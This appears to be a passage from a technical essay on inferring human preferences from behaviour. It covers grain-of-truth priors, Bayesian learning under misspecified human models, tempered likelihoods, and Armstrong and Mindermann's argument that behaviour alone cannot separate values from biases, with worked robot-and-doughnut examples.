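$$\nu_{R,h}(x_{1:n}) = P(x_{1:n} \mid R, h)$$

The mixture should give positive weight to the true pair of reward function and human model, $w(R^*, h^*) > 0$. A designer who commits to one human model $h_0$ includes only pairs of the form $(R, h_0)$. If $h_0$ is wrong, the mixture excludes the true pair, however broad the prior over reward functions is.

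The robot with the cup has a prior of 0.3 on $R_1$ (the owner cares about the rug) and assumes $\beta = 1$. Suppose $R_1$ is true, but the owner is often on the phone and goes around the rug only 60 per cent of the time. The robot's two hypotheses predict 88 per cent and 27 per cent. Its prior gives the right reward function substantial probability but contains no grain of truth, because neither hypothesis predicts the owner's actual behaviour. The next section describes what happens to the posterior in this case.

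If $\beta$ is unknown, $R_1$ with $\beta = 0.2$ predicts the correct average of 60 per cent. But if the phone is the real cause of the owner's slips, this hypothesis is still not the process that produced the data. The slips would come in clusters, and she might go around in 90 per cent of cases when her hands are free but 30 per cent during a call. The true human model includes whatever affects the choice, such as which routes she noticed, what she believed about the rug, and whether her habits are changing.

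It is cheap, as far as prediction goes, to add more human models. If the prior treats reward function and human model as independent, the weight of a pair is the product of two weights, so the error budgets add:

$$\ln\frac{1}{w(R)\,w(h)} = \ln\frac{1}{w(R)} + \ln\frac{1}{w(h)}$$

Adding a thousand equally likely human models to the million combinations of things the owner might care about raises the maximum number of bad predictions from 28 to 42. The main difficulties are getting the true model onto the list and then computing with every pair of model and combination.

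A simplicity prior over all computable processes would remove the need to list candidate models of the person. It contains a grain of truth if some program reproduces the probabilities of the person's choices. Learning could still take a long time. If the shortest such program had a million bits, the bound would allow 1.4 million bad predictions, which is 38 years' worth at a hundred choices a day. The actual number would probably be much lower, because shorter programs would predict the person's choices nearly as well long before then.

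### What accurate prediction leaves open

A simplicity prior over processes can satisfy the condition without containing any reward functions. It covers programs that predict behaviour, and the derivation of the bound doesn't require those programs to model what the person wants. If the mixture contains pairs of reward functions and human models, the learner gets a posterior over rewards, but different pairs can make the same predictions. For example, doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves the predictions of the Boltzmann formula unchanged. Later sections describe more harmful cases. A prior can also satisfy the condition by accident, if a wrong reward function and a wrong human model together predict exactly what the person does.

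The bound also covers only situations that arise, because each term in the sum is an error made at some point along the actual record. If there is no fire, the bound doesn't limit how wrong the learner may be about what the owner would do in one. Nachbar similarly observes that a player in a game can forecast the actual course of play perfectly and still be mistaken about how his opponent would respond to a move the player never makes.

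This matters more for a machine that acts, because its actions affect which situations it encounters. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) shows how severe the problem can be with a "dogmatic prior", which gives very high probability to the hypothesis that departing from a certain policy leads to zero reward forever. An agent with this prior follows the policy unless it expects very little reward from doing so, so it never gathers the evidence that would correct the prior. Similarly, a household robot that is almost sure its owner would be furious at being asked a question will never ask one.

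Leike and colleagues give the example of matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads. The first could win every round by showing only heads, and the second could win every round by countering the pattern. Neither knows at the start what game it is in. Leike and colleagues prove that there are dogmatic priors, each giving the truth some weight, under which both players keep playing this way forever. So giving the truth little weight only delays a learner that just observes, but a learner that acts may never find out the truth.

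Leike and colleagues avoid this problem with Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. This makes it explore enough to learn. A robot using this method would occasionally treat the rug as worthless because of a random draw. That is tolerable when only a rug is at risk, but Leike and colleagues also mention environments in which one wrong action causes a permanent loss, and exploring this way is itself dangerous there.

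### When the person is learning about the machine

So far, the owner has behaved as if the robot weren't watching her. In an assistance game, she may exaggerate a detour to make her preference clearer to the robot. Her behaviour then depends on what she thinks the robot will infer, and what it infers depends on how it thinks she behaves. The robot therefore needs a hypothesis in which she is modelling it, and she needs the equivalent about the robot. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem describes what happens once both have such beliefs, but not how to construct them.

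Leike and colleagues give a small example where the construction works. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose they play repeatedly, and each believes the other will cooperate until some step $t$, or until somebody defects, and then defect forever. The list of possible strategies has one for each $t$ and one that never defects first. Whatever weights a player gives these strategies, the best response is also on the list. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer on the list. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than the environment it is learning about.

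Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that the difficulty is general. In many repeated games, if players optimise and their beliefs are diverse enough, each will choose a strategy that the other was certain would not occur. In an example from his 2003 paper, two players each believe that the other shows heads with a fixed but unknown probability. Each estimates that probability from past rounds and responds to the estimate, so neither plays with a fixed probability, and each in effect assumes that the other is less sophisticated than himself.

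In matching pennies, the argument for the general result goes like this:

1. For any deterministic strategy of the first player, the second has a strategy that beats it in every round. Nachbar calls a counter-strategy of this sort an "evil twin".
2. Suppose the first player considers the evil twin possible and could learn to predict it. He would then see that he was going to keep losing and would switch, so his original strategy was not a best response to his belief.
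3. If the beliefs are diverse, every strategy that one player considers possible has an evil twin that the other considers possible. No deterministic strategy within the beliefs is then optimal.
4. Randomising does not help. As Nachbar (1996) explains in an earlier version of the 1997 paper, if a random strategy is a best response, so is every deterministic strategy it might turn into. If the beliefs contain one of those as well, step 3 applies to it.

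Three desirable properties therefore cannot all hold: the players can learn to predict any strategy included in the beliefs, the beliefs are diverse, and each player has a best response among the strategies the other considers possible. The 2003 version shows that this result still holds when players optimise only approximately and also randomise.

An evil twin can arise even when a person and her robot want the same thing. Suppose they meet in a corridor, and each gets 1 if they step to different sides and 0 if they collide. Neither side is safer than the other. The robot may get 0 whichever side it commits to, but if it knew the odds of the person stepping each way, it could average at least one half. Nachbar's theorem, as Wyeth and colleagues state it, covers games with these features, and the evil twin here is a person who always steps into the robot's way. Norman, an economist at Oxford,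 replies to Nachbar that players can still learn an equilibrium in an important class of these games, including coordination games, and gives two examples. Nachbar claimed only that nobody can rule out failure, not that it is likely. A shared goal seems to help, but the designer still has to decide which kinds of odd people to leave out of the prior.

### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues trace the general problem to Marcus Hutter's 2009 list of open questions. The task is to find a reasonably large class of policies that also contains the Bayes-optimal policies for agents who are uncertain over that class. Meeting both requirements at once is hard. A class made up of a single Nash equilibrium contains its own best responses, but it leaves the players nothing to learn. The class of all strategies contains every Bayes-optimal policy, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each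 member positive weight.

Computing the other player's behaviour directly leads to a regress, because the first player simulates the second, who is simulating the first. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that avoids this regress. It answers questions of the form "does program $T$ output 1 with probability greater than $p$?", where $T$ may itself query the oracle. A program could ask the oracle which of two outputs it is more likely to give and then give the other, which creates a version of the liar paradox. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random, with equal odds. The program then gives each output with probability one half, so neither answer is wrong. When the true probability is above or below $p$, the oracle must answer correctly.

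With such an oracle, Leike and colleagues build their class in three steps:

1. They list all probabilistic programs that can consult the oracle. Each one is a hypothesis about the environment, including any other agents in it. If a program might run for ever without an output, the oracle assigns the missing probability.
2. They show that the Bayesian mixture over this list is itself on the list.
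3. They show that the best policy is computable with the oracle. An agent choosing between actions $a$ and $b$, whose values $V$ lie between 0 and 1, writes a program that outputs 1 with probability $(V(a) - V(b) + 1)/2$. It then asks whether this exceeds one half. The answer is yes if $a$ is better and no if $b$ is better, and in a tie any answer will do.

An agent that plans with this mixture therefore has a grain of truth about other agents of the same kind. Wyeth and colleagues explain why Nachbar's theorem doesn't rule this out. Step 4 of his argument requires that for every random strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that makes only moves the random one could make. The oracle class doesn't meet this requirement because it contains a random strategy that, at step $t$, does the opposite of the $t$-th program on the list. Any deterministic strategy in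 the class is one of those programs, so it eventually makes a move that the random strategy would not make.

The 2016 paper's main convergence result was for agents who use Thompson sampling in an unknown game, while Kalai and Lehrer's players were purely Bayesian and knew the game. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, write that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to the original problem, and they supply one. They show that Bayesian players in a known repeated game come to play approximately like a Nash equilibrium. Their result for unknown games still requires Thompson sampling.

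*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles for agents that must predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe with the agent inside it, and the prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe whose agents resemble one another has a shorter description, so the agent starts out expecting others to behave as it does. When it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's and cooperates. In a machine that learns from people, the same prior would act as a human model in which people work somewhat like the machine. If they don't, the bound still applies, and the machine should still learn to predict them, but with more mistakes early on.

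### The price in computability

No program can do what a reflective oracle does, but Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles are **limit-computable**, meaning a program can produce a series of answers that converges to the right one. Their program starts with rough answers to the first few questions and checks them by running the programs concerned for a finite number of steps. It then refines the answers and adds more questions, backtracking whenever it reaches a contradiction. Each answer eventually settles, but there is no general way to tell when it has, so anyone who stops the program has a preliminary answer with no guarantee of how good it is.

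The players must also share one oracle, because there are many reflective oracles and they can settle the undetermined cases differently. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people in general. They speculate that it might suit people who share a culture.

*Fixed points in mortal population games*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points to infra-Bayesianism as another possible solution. In this theory, a hypothesis may describe only part of the environment, and the agent guards against the worst case in the rest, so no hypothesis has to describe the other player completely.

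Giving the machine a grain of truth about the person is easier than giving each a grain of truth about the other. The oracle class contains every computable person, whichever oracle we pick and whether or not she has access to it. An ideal Bayesian machine over that class would therefore have a grain of truth about her, even while she was learning about the machine. She could not run a full model of the machine, because its behaviour is not computable. A real machine also has to run on a computer, so it can consider only hypotheses that it has the computing power to evaluate. Those may well not include a person who is working hard to understand the machine.

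## What Bayesian learning does when the truth has no prior weight

Bayes' rule still produces a posterior when every hypothesis is false. It only compares the hypotheses with one another, so their posterior probabilities add up to one however badly they all fit. In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) worked out where the posterior concentrates as data accumulate.

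### Berk's theorem

Suppose a person's choices come independently from a process $\mu$ that is not on the list, and take two hypotheses that are, $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$. After $n$ choices the log of the posterior odds between them is

$$\ln\frac{w(\nu_1 \mid x_{1:n})}{w(\nu_2 \mid x_{1:n})} = \ln\frac{w(\nu_1)}{w(\nu_2)} + \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln\frac{\nu_1(x_t)}{\nu_2(x_t)}$$

The prior term stays fixed. By the law of large numbers, the average term in the sum approaches its expected value, which is a difference between two KL divergences:

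$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\ln\frac{\nu_1(x)}{\nu_2(x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \nu_2) - \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \nu_1)$$

If $\nu_1$ is closer to the truth in this sense, the sum grows in proportion to $n$, and the odds against $\nu_2$ grow exponentially. For a finite list, this is enough to prove that the posterior concentrates on whatever is closest to the truth in KL divergence. Berk proved a version for continuous parameters under some conditions. As *Convergence rate of Markov chain methods for genomic motif discovery* (2013) restates it, the posterior probability away from the best-fitting set also falls exponentially with the number of observations. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters.

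The "closest" hypothesis here is the one that best predicts behaviour. Its reward function matters only through the choices it predicts, so it can be far from the true one. Collecting more data doesn't help. In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) notes that the influence of the prior fades as the sample grows, but the effect of a wrong likelihood generally does not.

The closest hypothesis may not fit typical behaviour well, because KL divergence heavily penalises giving low probability to actions that do occur. Suppose an owner strongly prefers to walk around her rug but crosses it 5 times in 100, when she is carrying laundry and can't see it. One hypothesis makes the detour worth 10 to her, and another makes it worth 1, both with $\beta = 1$. Each detour shifts the natural log odds by 0.31 towards the strong preference, and each crossing shifts them by 8.7 towards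 the weak one. After 95 detours and 5 crossings, the odds have moved by a factor of about 870,000 towards the weak preference.

A human model that allows for occasional lapses avoids this. If the model includes a 10 per cent chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues' does, the same hundred choices favour the strong preference by about 200 million to one. Jewson describes such models, which assign more probability to extreme observations, as the traditional Bayesian remedy. They help with lapses that look like noise, but many human errors are biased in one direction.

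### A doughnut, worked through

A doughnut gives someone +1 now and costs her 2 later, so its net value to her is −1. When she decides, though, she weighs later costs at only 0.3 of their size. She therefore acts on $1 - 0.3 \times 2 = +0.4$, and with $\beta = 1$ she eats the doughnut with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.4}} = 0.599$$

A learner watches her and considers two hypotheses, "net +1" and "net −1". Both assume that she is unbiased, so they predict that she eats 73.1 and 26.9 per cent of the time. The ratio of these two numbers is $e$, so each doughnut she eats adds exactly 1 to the log-odds of "net +1", and each one she declines subtracts 1. The expected gain per observation is

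$$0.5987 - 0.4013 = 0.197$$

in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. After 100 observations, the expected log-odds are 19.7, which corresponds to about 370 million to one in favour of "net +1". Chance matters a good deal over 100 observations (the standard deviation is about 10), but one standard deviation below the average still gives odds of about 20,000 to one.

The losing hypothesis has the right reward function but loses because, combined with the wrong human model, it predicts far too few doughnuts. A robot that acts on the winning hypothesis will keep the cupboard full, and every doughnut she eats leaves her worse off by 1.

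If we add the true hypothesis, "net −1, but she weighs later costs at 0.3", with a prior probability of 0.001 and give the other two 0.4995 each, its log-odds against "net +1" start at $-\ln 499.5 = -6.21$. On average, they rise by only 0.041 nats per observation, which is the KL divergence between the two hypotheses' predictions. The true hypothesis therefore takes the lead after about $6.21/0.041 \approx 150$ observations. The table gives the posterior when the log-odds follow their expected path.

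| Observations | Net +1, unbiased | Net −1, unbiased | Net −1, biased (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.95% | 49.95% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 88% | 12% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 98.5% | under 0.01% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 89% | about 0 | 11% |
| 150 | 51% | about 0 | 49% |
| 200 | 12% | about 0 | 88% |
| 300 | 0.2% | about 0 | 99.8% |

A prior of one in a thousand was enough, as we would expect from the grain-of-truth bound. But for the first 50 observations, the learner with the truth on its list looks much like the learner without it. Both become almost certain that she benefits from doughnuts, so high confidence doesn't show that the list is complete.

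The recovery also depends on which other hypotheses are on the list. An unbiased hypothesis with a net value of +0.4 would make exactly the same predictions as the truth, so observing more doughnut choices would not change the odds between the two.

### When hypotheses tie

Berk used the term "asymptotic carrier" for the set of hypotheses on which the posterior eventually concentrates. This set can contain several hypotheses that are equally close to the truth, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never converges to a fixed distribution over them.

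Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider a learner who believes that a coin lands heads either 20 or 80 per cent of the time, when in fact it is fair. The two hypotheses are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds of the 80 per cent hypothesis by four, and each tail divides them by four, so the log-odds follow a random walk. If 55 of the first 100 tosses land heads, the learner gives odds of about a million to one for the 80 per cent hypothesis. A fair coin produces a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. As the tosses continue, the walk keeps returning to zero, and the learner can become just as certain of the 20 per cent hypothesis.

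Near-ties behave similarly for a long time. Take the owner who cares about her rug but goes around it only 60 per cent of the time. The hypothesis that she cares only about speed fits her behaviour better than the hypothesis that she cares about the rug, but only by 0.014 nats per choice. In the long run, that is enough for the robot to conclude that she doesn't care about the rug. If she went around it 61 per cent of the time, the robot would eventually conclude that she does. Until then, which hypothesis the robot favours depends largely on chance. If her lapses are independent, then after 1,000 choices the robot will usually be more than 99 per cent sure of one hypothesis, and the chance that it is the wrong one is about three in five.

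This problem occurs in biology, where Bayesian methods for reconstructing the family trees of species often give some trees spuriously high probabilities. *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) attributes this to comparing models that are all wrong to nearly the same degree.

When tied hypotheses make the same predictions, chance affects them equally, so it cannot separate them. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) shows that, with continuous parameters, the posterior then favours the hypotheses with the most neighbours that are nearly equivalent to them. In a two-dimensional model, the odds of a hypothesis on a line of equally good ones over an isolated one grow like the square root of the number of observations, which is a factor of about 100 after 10,000 observations. Reward learning easily produces such lines, because a change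 in the scale of the rewards can cancel a change in $\beta$. Having many equivalents is not evidence that a hypothesis has the right reward function.

Beliefs can also keep changing when no hypotheses are tied. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) describes a case in which every hypothesis is wrong but some come arbitrarily close to the truth. No bounded region of hypotheses keeps its weight permanently, yet the learner's predictions converge to the true probabilities. A machine in this position would get better at predicting a person without settling on an account of what she wants.

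*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends Berk's result to learners that act, for which the set of closest hypotheses depends on how often the learner takes each action. Suppose a robot that believes "net +1" leaves doughnuts on the counter, while one that believes "net −1" asks the evening before whether to buy any. When the doughnuts are on the counter, the person weighs later costs at 0.3 and eats 60 per cent of the time. The evening before, she weighs them at 0.9, so the doughnut seems worth −0.8 to her, and she says yes 31 per cent of the time. Each robot therefore collects data that strengthen the belief it already has.

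### Tempered likelihoods

Berk's theorem holds only under certain conditions, and Grünwald and van Ommen found an ordinary-looking problem in which a Bayesian learner did badly even though its list contained a good hypothesis. The learner predicted an outcome from up to 50 variables, only four of which mattered, and assumed that the noise was the same size everywhere. In the data, half the points were noisy and the other half sat exactly at zero. Although the points at zero lay on the correct line, the posterior moved towards models with more and more variables. Over the first 100 points, the average squared error was about three times that of the best model on the list. The same learner did very well when the noise was the same size everywhere.

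With 50 variables the learner eventually recovered, as the theory predicts. With 100 it took much longer, and Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that with infinitely many it would never recover. This happens because a Bayesian learner predicts with a weighted mixture of its hypotheses, and a mixture of bad hypotheses can predict better than the best single one. For example, an equal mixture of the 20 and 80 per cent coins gives the correct probability of heads for a fair coin. Bad hypotheses whose errors cancel in this way can keep their posterior weight.

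The repair is to raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1, which gives a **tempered** posterior:

$$P_\eta(R \mid \text{behaviour}) \;\propto\; P(\text{behaviour} \mid R)^{\eta}\cdot P(R)$$

At $\eta = 1$ this is Bayes' rule, and at $\eta = 0$ the learner never moves from its prior. At $\eta = 0.5$, a hundred observations count as fifty. Grünwald and van Ommen choose $\eta$ with an algorithm called SafeBayes:

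1. Pick a value of $\eta$ and go through the data in order.
2. Before each data point, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier points. Score how well a single hypothesis, drawn at random from that posterior, would predict the point on average.
3. Add up the scores, repeat for other values of $\eta$, and keep the value with the best total.

Step 2 scores hypotheses one at a time, so errors that cancel in the mixture still count against each hypothesis. In the main experiment, SafeBayes usually settled near $\eta = 0.4$ with 100 data points, and it predicted much better than standard Bayes. The usual Bayesian methods for choosing $\eta$ did not work because they favoured values close to 1. Grünwald and van Ommen call their example "evilly chosen" and say that nobody knows how often real data cause the same trouble. Jewson reviews other ways of setting the exponent, such as making the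 posterior's stated uncertainty match how much the estimates would vary if the data were collected again, but notes that one exponent cannot in general do this for every parameter.

Tempering slows a reward learner's convergence without changing what it converges to, because the exponent doesn't change how the hypotheses rank by KL divergence. The table applies tempering to the doughnut example.

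| Exponent $\eta$ | Odds for "net +1" over "net −1", both unbiased, after 100 observations | Observations before the true hypothesis leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 370 million to one | 150 |
| 0.4 | 2,700 to one | 380 |
| 0.1 | 7 to one | 1,500 |

The middle column shows the benefit of a smaller $\eta$. Suppose that after 100 days the person tells the robot that she wishes she ate fewer doughnuts, and the robot treats this as 100-to-one evidence for "net −1". With $\eta = 0.1$ for the observed choices, that is enough for the robot to favor "net −1", but with $\eta = 1$ the odds for "net +1" are still 3.7 million to one. The last column shows that when the truth is on the list, a smaller $\eta$ makes the learner take proportionally longer to find it.

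However, SafeBayes would not choose a small exponent here. With only the two unbiased hypotheses, a smaller exponent keeps weight on "net −1" for longer. That hypothesis predicts her behaviour worse, so the expected total score is best at $\eta = 1$. SafeBayes selects for predictive accuracy, and the hypothesis on the list that predicts best has the wrong reward function. Grünwald and van Ommen offer the method only for tasks in which the hypothesis closest in KL divergence is also the best one for the task, and recommend changing the model when it is not. Replacing the likelihood with some other measure of fit, another approach in Jewson's review, has the same problem, because a suitable measure would penalise errors about reward, which nobody observes.

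### Accurate prediction and hidden variables

The doughnut learner's predictions were off by 13 percentage points, but Steinhardt and Evans argue that a learner can predict very well and still be wrong about what a person wants. Preferences, beliefs and plans are hidden variables, so an error about them shows up in the data only if it changes the learner's predictions, and it often changes very few of them.

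**Biases.** Alice has nine days to write a paper. Doing the work has a utility of -1 on any day, and finishing brings a reward $R$ that shrinks slightly with each day of delay. A fully rational person would write it on the first day or never, but Alice waits until the last. Steinhardt and Evans ran two learners on her choices. One assumed that she was optimal apart from an unknown amount of noise. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to the reward being too small to justify the work. When she did write the paper, it attributed all her choices to noise, and its estimate of $R$ returned almost to its starting value. The other learner did better because its designers had allowed for procrastination by including hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give the present extra weight. It never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring about finishing.

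A learner can infer the wrong preferences when it doesn't know what a person knows, believes or remembers. If someone walks to a café that has already closed and the learner assumes she knew, it infers that she wanted a walk. If someone takes a drug that doesn't work, perhaps he believes in it, picked up the wrong bottle or likes the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. If someone keeps forgetting her passwords, a learner watching her keystrokes may infer that she likes resetting them.

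**Long-term plans.** Someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that models her as enjoying boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99 per cent of the time. Modelling her goal correctly allows a second system to be right every time, but small errors elsewhere in its model can outweigh that advantage. Suppose the second system wrongly expects occasional days off, and so gives each of her hundred actions a probability of 90 per cent. If the first system gives 99 per cent to another boring day and 1 per cent to what happens on day 100, Bayes' rule favours the first system by about 140 to one. Its error becomes visible when a short-cut to the goal appears, because it predicts that she will ignore the short-cut.

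The available data make plans harder to infer. Websites record short stretches of many people's behaviour, and even a long record of one person may show her reading course notes every night but not the exam or the job that followed.

Getting the mechanism right does not guarantee better predictions. Steinhardt and Evans accept that it is reasonable to expect a model with the right goal to get the details right too, such as which notes she reads and when she stops, but they point to a precedent in linguistics. Sentences have a tree structure, yet models built on that structure predicted the next word less well than models that treated text as a simple chain. We can't infer from this how often a wrong account of someone's goals will predict better than the right one. Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward function and concentrating on those.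 In the boring-task example, that would mean giving day 100 much more weight than the other days, but choosing the important days already requires some idea of what she is working towards.

Richer data would settle several of these cases. The learner could watch what the person does when there is a short-cut, or when she knows that the café is closed. But Steinhardt and Evans also describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The hypothesis that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behavior in a wide range of real and imagined situations. Steinhardt and Evans still think that a machine helping him should not offer him cigarettes at random moments. They think people judge such cases from their experience of addiction, which is hard to formalize. Some researchers propose relying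 on what people choose after long reflection. This still assumes that people act on their values once they have thought enough, and the problem of turning the proposal into a safe and practical algorithm remains unsolved.

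## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from biases

The learner in the doughnut example eventually found the truth because no other hypothesis on its list predicted the same behaviour. The unbiased hypothesis with a net value of +0.4 does predict the same behaviour, so if the designer adds it to the list, only the prior can separate it from the true hypothesis (biased, with a net value of −1). If the new hypothesis starts with a prior of 1 per cent and the true one with 0.1 per cent, the learner ends up assigning them probabilities of 91 and 9 per cent. The mean value of a doughnut is then +0.27, and a robot that acts on the mean keeps the cupboard full of doughnuts. This happens even though the prior contains a grain of truth and the learner predicts her behaviour as well as anyone could.

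The robot could separate these two hypotheses by asking her the evening before. She then says yes only 31 per cent of the time, while the new hypothesis predicts 60 per cent. But both kinds of choice also fit another unbiased hypothesis, in which a doughnut on the counter is worth +0.4 to her and one she orders in advance is worth −0.8. A designer who widens the list to include the truth may also add rival hypotheses like this one.

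### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a machine with all possible behavioural data could separate a person's values from her biases. They give the machine her complete policy $\pi$, which specifies what she would do in every situation. They describe her as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is her reward function and $p$ is her **planner**, which maps a reward function to a policy. The planner contains all her rationality and all her biases, so it serves as the human model. A pair is compatible with her behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$.

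Their first theorem is that every reward function belongs to some compatible pair. The proof pairs any $R$ with the planner that ignores its input and always returns $\pi$. Even knowing the complete policy therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

A machine in this position can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously either. The regret of a policy is the value lost by following it instead of the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Everitt and others on corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. To see why, take the reward function $R$ with the widest gap between its best and worst policies. The machine's regret under $R$ and its regret under $-R$ add up to that gap, so at least one of them is half of it or more.

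### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right pair

Results of this kind usually disappear once we assume that simple hypotheses are more likely. A planner that ignores its input and recites a whole life's behaviour looks like the sort of thing a simplicity prior would reject. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it would not. They compare the intended pair, meaning the one that people would find reasonable, with these alternatives:

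| Pair | What she wants | How she acts on it | What a machine serving her would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing | She follows $\pi$ regardless | Anything, since nothing matters |
| Fully rational | To do exactly what $\pi$ prescribes | She always takes the best action | Keep her behaving as she does |
| Fully anti-rational | To do anything except what $\pi$ prescribes | She always takes the worst action | Stop her behaving as she does |
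| Intended pair, negated | The opposite of what she really wants | She works against her own goals | Make her as badly off as possible |

They call the first three pairs degenerate. All four predict her behaviour perfectly. The argument about simplicity again measures complexity by the length of the shortest program:

1. Any program that outputs a compatible pair becomes a program for $\pi$ if we add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than $\pi$ itself.
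2. Any program for $\pi$ becomes a program for a degenerate pair if we add a few lines. For the fully rational pair, these lines define a reward of 1 for the action that $\pi$ would take and 0 for any other, and a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a few bits of the simplest compatible pair.
4. The intended pair also has to specify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and how large they are. That probably takes many more bits.

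Suppose each degenerate pair takes 50 more bits to describe than $\pi$ does, and the intended pair takes 1,000 more than $\pi$. A simplicity prior then favours each degenerate pair over the intended one by a factor of $2^{950}$, or about $10^{286}$. In the earlier example, about 140 choices were enough to overcome a 100-bit gap, because the cruder hypothesis predicted those choices less well. Here all the pairs predict the same choices, so no choice can narrow the gap.

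The negated pair differs from the intended pair only by two minus signs. If these were the only two candidates, the mean reward would be $R$ multiplied by the difference between their probabilities (intended minus negated). The machine would then do what she wants if the intended pair were one bit shorter than the negated pair, and the opposite if it were one bit longer.

### How much of this is proved

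Given a suitable programming language, steps 1 to 3 are theorems, and so is the claim that the negated pair is about as complex as the original. The choice of language matters because program length depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the intended pair and every other pair takes a very long program. They exclude such languages by requiring that operations like "negate both" or "apply the planner" take only a few bits. That seems fair, although there is no settled account of which languages count as reasonable.

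Using other measures of complexity makes little difference. A penalty on computing time might exclude the fully rational pair, whose planner has to work out $\pi$ again for every action it considers, but it would not exclude the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as $\pi$ does. Penalising only complex planners does not exclude the fully rational pair, and penalising only complex reward functions does not exclude the indifferent one. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude both pairs, but not a mixture that treats her as indifferent in some situations and fully rational in the rest.

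Step 4 is a conjecture, and Armstrong and Mindermann say their arguments for it are mostly qualitative. First, biases contain a lot of detail, which the intended pair has to include. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people disagree about what counts as a mistake. When psychologists tested the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles, people differed over which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Third, nobody has found a simple procedure for working out from behaviour what people want, although many have tried.

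The detail of human biases is weak evidence by itself, because $\pi$ has to contain the same detail. The comparison depends on how many bits the intended pair needs on top of $\pi$. Suppose the brain holds a reward function and runs a planner on it, and the shortest program for her behaviour does the same. Then the intended pair is the simplest, and the degenerate pairs are a few bits longer because they have to be built from it. Steps 1 to 3 don't rule this out.

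The better reason to accept step 4 is that brains do not seem to work this way. Christiano, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, describes human decisions as the product of a messy collection of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. If so, the shortest program for a person's behaviour probably looks more like a simulation of those processes than like a planner with a reward function. Dividing the behaviour into wants and mistakes would then take extra bits. He adds that the most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which is not what we want a robot to maximise.

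A machine with a complete table of someone's behaviour still doesn't know what to do for her. This is a difference from physics, where the argument might also seem to apply, since someone could "explain" everything with an empty universe and a law that lists every event, yet physicists manage to prefer better laws. Physicists mainly want to predict what would happen under various conditions, and a complete table of those results would let them do that.

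### Normative assumptions

In Christiano's "easy" problem, the machine has such a table and unlimited computing power, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers the problem wide open. A more accurate model is normally better in machine learning, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine imitate her. To do better than she does, the machine needs a model of her errors to identify which parts of her behaviour to leave out. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair".

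Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the designer has to add **normative assumptions**, which are assumptions about the reward function or the planner that no observation could establish. They compare this to David Hume's point that facts about what is the case never imply what ought to be. *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* describes Armstrong's joint prior over reward functions and policies as essentially the same as these assumptions.

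The value a machine infers from the two kinds of doughnut choice depends on such an assumption. If the designer assumes that the person is unbiased when she decides the evening before, the machine infers a net value of −0.8, which has the right sign and is close to the true −1. If the designer assumes instead that people reveal what they really want when the doughnut is in front of them, the machine infers +0.4 from the same data. Asking her which choice she stands by does not avoid the problem, because her answer is more behaviour, which a complete policy already includes. The machine would still have to assume that her answers are better evidence of her values than her eating.

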